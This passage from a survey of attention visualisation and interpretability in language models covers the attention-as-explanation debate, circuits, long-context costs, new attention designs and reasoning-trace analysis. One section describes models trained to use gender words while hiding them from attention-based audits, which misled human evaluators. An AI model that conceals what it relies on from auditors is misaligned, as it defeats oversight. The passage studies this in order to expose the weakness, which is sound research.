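Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlations but object to the alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, so no single model would necessarily produce all of them. For a film review of average length, 179 words, they could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

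"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether each task needs attention at all by replacing the learned weights with equal ones. This makes almost no difference on two sets of news texts. The paper leaves those datasets out of its later analysis because attention weights can't explain much if the model doesn't need them.

Their next test used the weights in a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. If the BiLSTM's weights pick out informative words, they should help this model too. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared them with equal weights and with the weights of an adversary, a second BiLSTM trained to copy the first one's predictions while attending differently. Its training loss was

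loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ pushes the attention further from the original. The scores below are F1.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
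| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on all four tasks, while the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The learned weights therefore tend to mark words that are informative on their own, rather than arbitrary ones.

This is slightly different from being faithful. The adversary that supplied these weights still scored 0.905 on the long film reviews, although its weights were a poor guide for the simple model, because each of its vectors already contained information from other words. So a BiLSTM can predict well without giving high weights to the informative words, and the simple model's results don't show whether the original BiLSTM relied on them. The diabetes result is also less clear than it looks, because that adversary's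 own score had already dropped to 0.690.

With a smaller λ, the adversaries matched the original models on all four tasks and still attended quite differently, though less so than in Jain and Wallace's search. How easy this is depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging how two sentences relate, but couldn't get the adversary to attend differently.

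The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that different attention weights can lead to the same predictions in some tasks, and they warn against treating attention as the one true explanation of a decision. They maintain that it can still be a plausible explanation, and that people should judge whether it is.

### Models trained to hide what they use

The experiments so far concern words that receive a lot of attention. Someone checking a model for bias may be more interested in a word that receives almost none, such as "she" in a job application. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use such words while barely attending to them. They added a penalty to the training loss:

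penalty = −λ log(1 − Σ_{t∈I} α_t)

I is the set of words that the model should appear to ignore, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0 if these words receive no attention, 0.69λ if they receive half of it and 4.6λ if they receive 99%. For models with several heads, Pruthi and colleagues averaged the penalty over the heads. In a second version, they penalised the head that attended most to these words, because an auditor might inspect the heads one by one, as users of BertViz do.

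The table shows BERT's results with the averaged penalty and λ = 0.1. The attention values are the share of attention going from [CLS], the token whose final vector BERT uses for classification, to the hidden words.

| Task | Hidden words | Accuracy without these words | Normal accuracy | Normal attention | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
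| Gender of a biography's subject | Gender words | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | Below 0.001% |
| Film review with an unrelated sentence added | The review itself | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | Below 0.01% |

The second row is the clearest example. Without gender words, BERT could identify the person's gender only 72.8% of the time, so a model with 99.9% accuracy must be using them. A user who looked at that model's attention from [CLS] would conclude that it doesn't use them.

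Pruthi and colleagues also restricted BERT's attention so that information from the hidden words couldn't reach [CLS] through words that were allowed to receive attention. In every layer, hidden words could attend only to hidden words and the other words only to each other, while [CLS] could attend to both groups.

A model can compensate for a tiny attention weight with a very long vector. Pruthi and colleagues observed this in a simple model that attends directly to word embeddings, where the hidden words' vectors grew much longer during training. Weighting each curve by vector length would help to reveal this. The BiLSTM didn't need longer vectors because it could pass the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the hidden words' attention weights to exactly zero after training, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies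 by gender correctly, while the simple model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

The models learned this behaviour from a penalty designed to produce it, so the results don't show that ordinary models do the same. Even so, they make a missing curve poor evidence that a model doesn't use a word. If a company shows a regulator its model's attention, the regulator also needs to know how the company trained the model.

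### What do people infer from attention?

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students short biographies, a BiLSTM's prediction of each person's occupation, and highlights based on its attention. For each biography, the students judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They saw 50 examples from each of three models, all about 96% accurate and all reliant on gender. After each set of 50, they rated how well the highlights captured the reasons for the predictions, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly).

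| Model | Guesses judged to be influenced by gender | Average rating of the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained to hide gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |

The highlights from the model that hid gender words were nearly as convincing as the ordinary ones, because this model still emphasised relevant words such as "medicine". The adversary usually put all its attention on a single uninformative word, which made the students suspicious.

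The study had only three students, although they agreed almost perfectly. They saw highlighted words instead of curves, and couldn't change the text or compare heads. The study is good evidence that manipulated attention can mislead people, but it provides little evidence of how often people draw wrong conclusions from ordinary models. A more informative study would have users of a viewer predict how the output changes when someone edits the text, and compare their predictions with those of people who saw only the text.

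Asking people which display they prefer measures how plausible the displays seem, not how well they describe the model. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison for TransSHAP and LIME, two methods that score the importance of words. Users slightly preferred LIME overall, but preferred TransSHAP on some details, such as the positioning of visual elements.

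### What carries over to transformers?

Most studies in this debate used models much simpler than BERT or GPT-2. Jain and Wallace, like Wiegreffe and Pinter, relied mainly on BiLSTMs with one attention layer just before the prediction. Serrano and Smith name multi-head attention and self-attention among the designs they didn't test. Only Pruthi and colleagues included a transformer.

The problem of mixed vectors clearly applies to transformers. A BiLSTM mixes the words before the attention layer, and a transformer's earlier layers do the same, as Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT. They also proved that different attention weights can produce the same output in a transformer, but only when the text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions.

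However, Serrano and Smith's numbers don't transfer to BERT, because they removed items from a layer that feeds straight into the prediction. A head in BERT is one of 144, and its output passes through all the later layers, which may discard or amplify it. Removing the largest weight from one head could therefore change the decision far less often than in their models, or start a chain of changes in later heads.

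The test with equal weights also has a different meaning in a transformer. A BiLSTM can do well with equal weights because information has already passed between its words. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention. Making the weights equal in every head would remove the model's ability to weight some words more than others, so the BiLSTM results don't show that transformers can do without their attention patterns. A trained transformer can, however, lose many individual heads without much harm.

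In a survey without new measurements, Palikhe and colleagues argue that the gap between plausible and faithful explanations is wider in language models because of their size and complexity, and that a convincing explanation may not reflect what happens inside them. The methods they selected also suggest the direction of research. The attention-based methods, including BertViz and exBERT, are for models with an encoder. For models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, the survey lists methods based on prompts, word importance or interventions inside the network.

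### One task, many attention patterns

A real and stable pattern in a transformer may still not reveal how the model solves its task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using a language made up only of brackets. "[()]" is valid, while "([)]" isn't, because its brackets close in the wrong order. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

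The textbook solution to bracket matching is a stack, a list where each opening bracket is added when it appears and removed when its closing bracket arrives. A head that worked like a stack would have an easily readable pattern, with a heavy curve from the current position to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier work had reported such patterns. Wen and colleagues trained many two-layer transformers in the usual way and found that their attention patterns typically don't look like this. In their examples, all the models were at least 97% accurate, but the second-layer patterns varied widely and often had no obvious connection to the task.

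The mathematics explains how this is possible. A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may follow, so the model can solve the task if the two contributions of each pair cancel. Wen and colleagues assume that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, meaning how many brackets are open at that point. Let s(x, q) be the score that bracket x receives from an attending closing bracket q. Their balance condition then requires that

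s(opening, q) − s(closing, q) is the same for every q

for each matching pair. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, so the opening bracket's weight is always the same multiple of its partner's. The model can then learn value vectors that cancel at this ratio.

Equal attention satisfies the condition. Suppose the text so far is "[()" and the last bracket gives each of the three brackets a weight of 1/3. If the value of ")" is the exact opposite of the value of "(", the output is

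(v_[ + v_( − v_() / 3 = v_[ / 3

The value vectors make the output depend only on "[", so the model can predict "]". A drawing would show three identical curves leaving the last bracket, with no sign that the head had isolated the unmatched one.

Models that came closer to the balance condition tended to generalise better, and a training term that encouraged balance helped models handle longer texts.

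This result compares different models that solve the same task, so it doesn't mean that the weights in any one of them are irrelevant. The models are also small and the language is artificial. But the result undermines the common inference that a head with no recognisable pattern isn't doing the task, as well as the inference that a recognisable pattern indicates the method people would use. Wen and colleagues note that their criticism applies to studying components in isolation, and doesn't contradict research on how a particular model's components interact.

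### How to test a hypothesis from a view

An attention view suggests a hypothesis that an intervention in the model can test. The nurse and doctor example is convenient because the two sentences differ in one word and the effect on the output is large.

One first has to state the claim precisely enough for it to fail. "Head h makes GPT-2 biased" is too vague. A better version is "head h moves information from the occupation word to the position of 'told', and this raises the probability of 'her' relative to 'him'". The outcome to measure is then

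D = ln(P(her) / P(him))

D is ln(0.90 / 0.06), or 2.71, for the sentence with "nurse" and ln(0.18 / 0.68), or −1.33, for the one with "doctor". Swapping the word therefore changes D by 4.04. The next step is to find how much of this change passes through head h.

The most direct test is to block the attention link in head h only, by setting the score from "told" to "nurse" to minus infinity, as the attention mask does for later tokens, and then run the rest of the model. If the claim is right, D should fall. However, the other weights in the row will grow, which could itself change the output. The result is more trustworthy if it also appears when the weight is instead set to zero after softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged but makes the row sum to less than 1.

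Ablation removes the whole head, so it tests whether the head matters but not whether the link to "nurse" is the reason. Setting the head's output to zero also removes anything the head adds on every text, such as a constant from an attention sink, which later layers may depend on. Replacing the output with its average over many texts avoids this problem.

Activation patching comes closest to the claim. One runs the model on both sentences, copies the head's output at "told" from the "doctor" run into the "nurse" run, and lets the later layers continue. The two sentences must have the same number of tokens so that the positions match. The share of the change that the head accounts for is

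share = (D_patched − D_nurse) / (D_doctor − D_nurse)

If patching lowered D from 2.71 to 1.50, for example, the share would be 1.21 / 4.04, or about 30%. Shares for different heads needn't add up to 100%, because one head's output can affect another's.

Patching can also test the attention weights, which exBERT draws as curves, separately from the values. One can copy only the weights from the "doctor" run and keep the values from the "nurse" run, or do the reverse. The attention patterns in the last three layers looked the same for both sentences, so copying the weights there should change the output little. If copying the values changes it a lot, the heads in those layers carry the gender association in a part of the calculation that exBERT doesn't show.

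Any disturbance inside a model may shift the output somewhat, so even a large effect is hard to interpret without a comparison. One should repeat the intervention on control heads, preferably from the same layer and with similar weights on "nurse". Blocking the link to a neutral word such as "visited" is another useful control.

Finally, the test needs many sentences that vary the occupations, the wording and the positions of the nouns. One of the 144 heads will always have the largest effect on any single sentence, so the final count should use sentences left out of the search for that head.

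### A worked case: who receives the drink?

The best-known example of this approach, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The paper identifies a circuit, a group of components that together produce this behaviour. The circuit finds the name that occurs twice, rules it out and outputs the other name. The table shows where the main groups of heads would have their heavy curves.

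| Heads | Heavy curve in this sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" to first "John" | Detect that the name is repeated |
| Induction heads | Second "John" to the "and" after the first | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" to second "John" | Stop the name movers from attending to "John" |
| Name-mover heads | Final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the probability of "Mary" |

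In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers so that the name movers attend less to both occurrences of "John". A head view of one layer can't show this, because it doesn't connect one head's output with another head's query. For the S-inhibition heads, it shows a heavy curve from the end of the sentence to "John", which a reader could easily mistake for support for the wrong answer.

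Another group of heads, the negative name movers, writes the opposite of what the name movers write and makes the model less confident in its answer. The paper speculates that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. The effect resembles copy suppression, in which a thick curve to a word coincides with a lower probability for that word.

The researchers found it easiest to work backwards from the output. They first looked for the heads that directly affect the score of "Mary", then for the heads that determine where those heads attend, and so on. An attention view helps at each step in guessing what a head does, but the interventions determine which heads belong to the circuit.

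Ablation alone would have been misleading because the model has backup name movers. These heads don't normally move "Mary" to the output, but they start to when the researchers disable the regular name movers. If the regular heads contribute 3 points to the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John", and the backup heads add 2 points once the regular heads are disabled, the measured loss is only 1 point. A user who saw a heavy curve to "Mary", removed the head and noticed little change might wrongly conclude that the curve was irrelevant.

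An ablation study can deal with this in two ways. It can hold the outputs of the other heads at their normal values, which measures what the removed heads contribute directly, or it can remove regular and backup heads together, which measures how much the model depends on the whole group. The study should report which method it used, because the two methods measure different things.

The circuit describes how GPT-2 small gets the answer right, but the model does so on only some prompts, which is partly why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses this task. The model's accuracy in that study was 79.7%. Its failures allow a stricter test of an explanation taken from an attention view. If attention from the final "to" to "Mary" produces the answer, it should usually be weaker in the sentences where GPT-2 chooses "John", and restoring it should correct some of the errors.

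## What can be shown for long texts and current models?

A 16-token sentence produces 144 × 256 = 36,864 attention weights in BERT-base, which fit into 74 kilobytes at two bytes each. The number of weights per head grows with the square of the text length. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a text of 10,000 tokens needs

32 × 32 × 10,000² × 2 bytes = 204.8 billion bytes

or about 205 GB. Llama 3.1 8B has this layout, and its parameters take up only about 16 GB at the same precision. The attention mask sets almost half of the weights to zero, but the rest would still need 102 GB.

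Long texts are also hard to draw. If each token takes up 20 pixels, a column of 10,000 tokens is 200,000 pixels tall, or about 185 ordinary screens.

### Why fast attention code never stores the matrix

A model can compute its output without holding the whole attention matrix in memory. Hugging Face says that basic attention code slows the model down by writing out the full matrix, and that faster versions rearrange the calculation to move less data. One of these, FlashAttention, processes the matrix in blocks small enough to fit in the processor's fast on-chip memory.

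For each attending token, the code keeps one running sum of the exponentials and another of the value vectors multiplied by their exponentials. In head a of the running example, the exponentials for "chase" are 16, 1, 1 and 2. With blocks of two tokens, the calculation goes as follows.

| Block | Running total | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 17 | 16 v_dogs + v_chase |
| cats, [SEP] | 20 | 16 v_dogs + v_chase + v_cats + 2 v_[SEP] |

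Dividing the last sum by 20 gives the same result as using the weights 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. But the code only has the total of 20 after the last block, when it has already discarded the separate exponentials, so it never holds the weight of 0.80 in memory. Real code also subtracts the largest score so far from every score to keep the exponentials from becoming too large, and rescales the running results when a larger score appears.

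This explains a puzzle in *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a post on Hugging Face's forum. The user wanted to speed up Whisper, a speech-recognition model, but needed a timestamp for every word, which seemed to work only with the slow attention code. The fast versions rejected requests for attention weights because they have no finished weights to return, although the request appeared only to collect numbers the model had already computed.

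### Getting the weights from the Hugging Face library

To get attention weights from the Hugging Face library, users usually have to change two settings. The first is `output_attentions=True`, without which the output contains no weights, as Hugging Face's *Model outputs* explains. The second is `attn_implementation="eager"`, which selects basic attention code that forms the weights. The default in release 5.12 is SDPA, PyTorch's built-in attention function, which automatically selects a fast method on Nvidia hardware.

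The documentation for that release describes the weights as an optional result of an attention function, so a request for them may return nothing. The sample code for BertViz requests the weights but doesn't select "eager", so anyone who runs it with a recent release should add that setting and check that the result isn't empty. According to Hugging Face's *gpt oss*, the gpt-oss models don't support SDPA because their sink term requires the scores before softmax. The page recommends two other fast methods, so a user who wants the weights still has to choose "eager".

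A user can process a long text with fast code and then switch to "eager" mode for a short excerpt without reloading the model. The excerpt's attention weights will differ from those in the full text, because its tokens can no longer attend to the rest of the text.

A program can avoid this by computing only the rows of interest. It saves the keys from the full run and multiplies them by the query of one token. For 10,000 tokens and 1,024 heads, this gives about 10 million weights, or 20 MB. A viewer needs only these weights to show a token's outgoing attention when the user points at it.

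### What BertViz can handle

BertViz is designed for shorter inputs and, according to its documentation, may run slowly on very long texts or large models. On Colab, Google's hosted notebook service, long inputs can disconnect the session.

The recommended remedy is to load fewer layers. Setting `include_layers=[5, 6]` restricts the head view or the model view to the sixth and seventh layers, since layers are numbered from 0. The model view also has an `include_heads` setting. These filters reduce the number of matrices but not their size. A single layer of 12 heads still has 12 million weights for a text of 1,000 tokens, so the filters help more with large models than with long texts.

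### Designs that change the matrix

Many newer models change attention to save memory and time. The table lists open models from 2024 and 2025 that use the main designs.

| Design | Open models | What an attention view can show |
|---|---|---|
| Heads share keys and values | Llama 3, Qwen3, gpt-oss | A full matrix for every head |
| Sliding window | Gemma 3, gpt-oss | In some layers, only attention to nearby tokens |
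| Learned sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Only attention to tokens that a selector picked |
| Linear attention | Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear | No softmax matrix in most layers |
| State-space layers | Granite 4.0, Nemotron-H | No softmax matrix in those layers |

Sharing keys and values changes the view least. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 32 heads in eight groups of four, and the heads in a group share one set of keys and values. Every head still has its own queries and therefore its own attention matrix. But if two heads in a group attend to the same token, they read the same value vector and differ only in how they write it to the residual stream.

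With a sliding window, a token can attend only to the most recent tokens. Gemma 3 has five layers with a window of 1,024 tokens for every layer with full attention. In gpt-oss, every other layer has a window of 128 tokens, which is about 1% of a 10,000-token text. Curves to tokens outside the window are therefore missing by design, and their absence is no evidence about the content. Information can still travel further through several layers. A layer with a window of 128 can move it at most 127 tokens, so a distance of 500 takes at least four such layers, or one layer with full attention. A visualisation should mark the blocked area so that readers don't mistake it for weights near zero.

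In DeepSeek-V3.2, the tokens that can receive attention depend on the text. A small module called an indexer scores all earlier tokens and keeps up to 2,048 of them for each attending token. The attention heads then apply softmax to this selection only. A weight of zero could mean that the indexer left out a token the head would have scored highly. DeepSeek trained the indexer to match attention summed over the heads, so a token with a high weight in only one head could have a low total and be left out for all of them.

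### Layers without a softmax matrix

Linear attention replaces the exponential of q · k with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a fixed function. This lets the layer keep one running summary of all earlier keys and values instead of comparing every pair of tokens. State-space layers, such as those in Mamba, also carry a summary from token to token. If x_i is the input to one channel of the layer at position i, s_i the summary and y_i the output, then

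s_i = M_i s_(i−1) + b_i x_i

y_i = c_i · s_i

M_i controls how much of the old summary remains, b_i controls how the new input enters it, and c_i controls what the layer reads from it. In Mamba, all three depend on the current token.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) show in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* that one can still derive a matrix from these equations. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly turns the output into a weighted sum of all inputs so far:

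y_i = Σ_{j≤i} [c_i · (M_i ⋯ M_(j+1) b_j)] x_j

The expression in square brackets acts as the weight from token i to token j. Suppose the summary is a single number, b and c are 1, and M is 0.5 at every position. The third token has a weight of 0.25 on the first token, 0.5 on the second and 1 on itself. If M falls to 0.1 at the third token, the first two weights fall to 0.05 and 0.1, because the layer has discarded most of the older content.

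In plain linear attention, the corresponding weight is φ(q_i) · φ(k_j). Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use versions that also overwrite old content, so the weight between two tokens depends on the tokens in between, as it does in Mamba.

A viewer could draw these weights as curves, but it would have to treat them differently from softmax weights, because they don't have to sum to 1 and some can be negative. There are also far more matrices, because every channel has its own. The smallest released Mamba model has 24 layers of 1,536 channels, which makes 36,864 matrices for one text, compared with 144 in BERT-base. A viewer therefore has to average them in some way, which can hide a pattern just as averaging over heads can.

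Many recent models mix the two kinds of layer. Only 12 of Qwen3-Next's 48 layers have softmax attention, so drawing the attention in those 12 doesn't show how information moves between tokens in the other 36.

### Keeping fewer links or pooling tokens

For long texts, a program can keep only the strongest links. If it stores the ten largest weights in each row, with two bytes for each weight and two for its position, the 205 GB shrink to about 410 MB. This works well for focused heads, but if a head spreads its attention evenly over 10,000 tokens, the ten links contain only 0.1% of the row's total weight. In many heads, the strongest link would also go to an attention sink. The drawing should therefore show how much of each row's weight it leaves out.

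Another remedy is to pool neighbouring tokens. Blocks of 50 tokens reduce a matrix of 10,000 × 10,000 weights to 200 × 200 averages, and all 1,024 heads then fit into 82 MB. But a single weight of 0.80 between two tokens adds only 0.80 / 2,500 = 0.00032 to the average for their blocks. If attention were spread evenly over the whole text, every pair of tokens would have a weight of 0.0001, so the strong link would barely stand out. Storing the largest weight for each pair of blocks alongside the average would preserve that link.

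A user can also draw fewer heads, if they know which to choose. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads by how much they contribute to the scores of the output tokens. It tests the ranking on questions about long texts in which the answer doesn't repeat the question's wording. Removing the top 50 heads from Qwen3-8B cut its average score, based on overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0. Removing 50 heads chosen by the best ranking based on attention weights only cut it to 0.292, so a user who selected heads by their thick curves would have missed many of the retrieval heads. Without the 50 heads ranked highest by contribution, the model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training, so those heads seem to be fairly specific to retrieval.

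### Training a model to have fewer links

While the methods so far simplify the drawing, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) simplify the model in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They continue training an existing model with a penalty on the number of active attention links, while requiring it to predict text about as well as before. They report that it can do this with well under 1% of the links. The groups of components needed for particular tasks also became much smaller.

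This would make attention views easier to read because most curves would be absent rather than faint. However, it requires extra training, and the resulting view describes the retrained model. The original may have solved the same task differently, as Wen and colleagues' bracket models did. Sparsity also doesn't solve the problem of length. A head with an attention mask has about 50 million possible links in a 10,000-token text, and 0.5% of those is still 250,000 curves.

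### From tokens to sentences in Thought Anchors

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These texts can run to thousands of tokens, but they can be divided into sentences. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) uses this division to look for sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of the reasoning.

They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model from DeepSeek with 48 layers of 40 heads. They chose ten difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 4,208 tokens but only 144 sentences. The full attention matrices for a response of that length would take up about 68 GB.

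Bogdan and colleagues reduce the matrices in three steps:

1. For each head, they average the attention weights over all pairs of tokens between two sentences. If sentence a has n_a tokens and sentence b has n_b, the result is S_ab = Σ_{i∈a} Σ_{j∈b} A_ij / (n_a n_b).
2. For each sentence b, they average S_ab over the later sentences, leaving out those fewer than four sentences away. This gives a score for how much attention the sentence receives from a distance.
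3. For each head, they calculate the kurtosis of these scores, which measures how strongly a few extreme values stand out. They average it over the responses.

Suppose a head gives one sentence in a hundred a score of 1 and the others 0. The kurtosis of its scores is then about 98. If it gives half of the sentences a score of 1, the kurtosis is 1. Heads with a high kurtosis are called receiver heads, because they concentrate their attention on a few sentences that seem to broadcast information to the rest of the text.

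Step 1 divides by the number of tokens in the attended sentence, so a 30-token sentence scores only a third as much as a 10-token sentence that receives the same total attention. Kurtosis ignores scale, so a head that gives all distant sentences very little attention can rank highly if it gives one of them slightly more than the others.

There is no fixed cutoff for a receiver head either. Bogdan and colleagues use the top 16, 32 or 64 heads in different analyses. The heads' kurtosis scores on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half, so the same heads tended to be selective in both. The top 16 heads also favoured similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. Randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

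These heads attended most to sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to sentences that carried out calculations. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a second reasoning model, gave broadly the same result. The most attended sentences also received 1.8 times as much attention in the Qwen reasoning model as in its base version, but there was no such difference between the Llama models.

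### Do receiver heads and their sentences matter?

In the first of three causal checks, Bogdan and colleagues had the model rewrite its response 100 times from each sentence onwards. They compared the final answers it reached when it kept the original sentence with those it reached when the replacement had a different meaning. Plans and expressions of doubt again mattered more than calculations. They then measured how much each sentence changed the probability of later ones, and compared this with attention from the top 64 heads. The average rank correlation was weak, at 0.22, but it was positive in 18 of the 20 responses.

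The second check blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those from rewriting, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking a sentence gives the model an input unlike anything in its training, and that unfamiliarity may cause some of the change.

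The third check removed heads and measured accuracy on 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The control heads came from the same layers as the receiver heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference was statistically significant with 512 heads removed, but removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. This suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than others, though the effect was significant only when more than a quarter of the model's 1,920 heads were removed. The result doesn't establish that receiver heads matter because of the sentences they attend to. Testing that would require blocking only the links to those sentences.

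A sentence's position also affects its score. Later in the text, attention is spread over more earlier sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But late sentences are also closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues leave out nearby pairs but don't otherwise correct for position. They found no sign that position effects invalidated their results.

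### Following one chain of thought

In the main example in *Thought Anchors*, a model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five base-16 digits, at four binary digits each, make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead, which leads it to 19.

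Sentence 13 was the most influential in the response when measured by rewriting. The receiver heads attended strongly to sentences that begin a new stage, such as sentence 34, which introduces the formula for counting bits. Blocking attention to a sentence showed which later sentences depended on it. Sentence 12 expresses doubt about the first answer. Blocking it markedly affected sentence 43, which states the conflicting answer of 19, and sentence 66, which attributes the conflict to leading zeros. A token-level drawing of this response would have thousands of rows.

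Bogdan and colleagues also released a website that draws each sentence as a node, with larger nodes for more important sentences and dashed lines between sentences that affect each other. The nodes and lines come from the rewriting experiment, not from attention weights, although the drawing looks like a simplified attention view. In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day course project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the methods to legal reasoning and also found influential sentences there.

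### InTraVisTo and the states between layers

Some newer tools draw more than attention. InTraVisTo's flow diagram combines attention with the feedforward networks and the residual stream, and its other main view is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Each cell contains the vocabulary entry that best matches the vector at that point. To find it, Brunello and colleagues rescale the vector x and multiply it by a matrix that turns it into a score for every entry:

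P(token) = softmax((x / rms(x)) W_l), with W_l = (1 − l/L) W_in + (l/L) W_out

Here rms(x) is the root mean square of the numbers in x, l is the layer, and L is the number of layers. W_in comes from the input embeddings, and W_out is the matrix the model uses for its final prediction. At layer 8 of 32, the mixture is three quarters W_in and one quarter W_out.

The grid shows information that curves don't, but no training supports this particular mixture. In the digit-reversal example, some cells in the lower layers contain fragments such as "widet" and "ainer". These could mean that the vector doesn't correspond to any single token, or that the mixture is wrong for that layer.

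The user can also edit a vector h by replacing one token's direction with another's:

h_new = h + (h · e_old)(e_new − e_old)

where e_old and e_new are the two tokens' vectors, scaled to a length of 1. This makes it possible to test a guess without programming, as Brunello and colleagues did when they inserted the missing 8.

The flow diagram has the same size problem as other attention views. A full diagram of 32 layers would be very tall, so the published example shows only the top five layers for a short question about the capital of Italy. A filter keeps the strongest attention links and hides the rest. Small differences in the diagram are also hard to interpret. In the digit example, the feedforward network that produced the 8 supplied 1.7% of the flow, while the other parts of that layer supplied at least 1.8%. Brunello and colleagues interpret this as a sign that its contribution was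 slightly too weak, but a gap of 0.1 percentage points in one example is very little evidence.

### Models without access to the weights

All these methods require the model's internal numbers. Companies that offer a model only through an interface, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, don't provide its attention weights, so outsiders can't draw them. Users can still change the input and observe how the output changes, a method called perturbation.

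For the sentence about the man who visited the nurse, a user could replace "nurse" with "doctor" and compare the probabilities of "her" and "him". If the interface returns only text, the user has to estimate these probabilities by sampling many answers. With 100 samples, a share near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so detecting small effects takes many more samples. The comparison measures the word's total effect on the output, which an attention view can't do, but it doesn't show which heads or intermediate tokens were involved. Deleting one word at a time can also miss a word's influence when another word carries the same information.

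It is important to check that a perturbation tool actually queries the model. Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, present a tool that works with any language model and adds no computing cost to it. It represents each word by a vector of 50 numbers from GloVe, an older collection of word vectors, and adds them up to get a vector E for the prompt. It then removes each word's vector e_k and calculates three scores:

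- The change in direction is (1 − cos(E, E − e_k)) / 2.
- The change in length is |‖E‖ − ‖E − e_k‖| / ‖E‖.
- The third score adds up the sizes of the numbers in e_k, giving more weight to those with the opposite sign to E.

The product of the three is the word's importance. This calculation doesn't use a language model, so a prompt gets the same scores whichever model receives it. Because addition doesn't depend on order, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" also get the same scores.

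The printed values in the worked example also can't come from the printed formulas. In "The AI system processes natural language effectively", five of the seven words have a direction score above 0.5. Under the formulas, each of these five would have to contribute more than the full length of E in E's own direction, and the scores of the other two words are too small to cancel the excess.

Regenerating a response from a chosen sentence, as in *Thought Anchors*, requires querying the model but not access to its internal values. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thought Branches* that interpreting a model's reasoning requires this kind of resampling. The interface has to show the chain of thought and let the user continue it from any point. The method also takes a lot of computation. For a response of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, 100 continuations from every sentence would produce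 roughly 30 million tokens.
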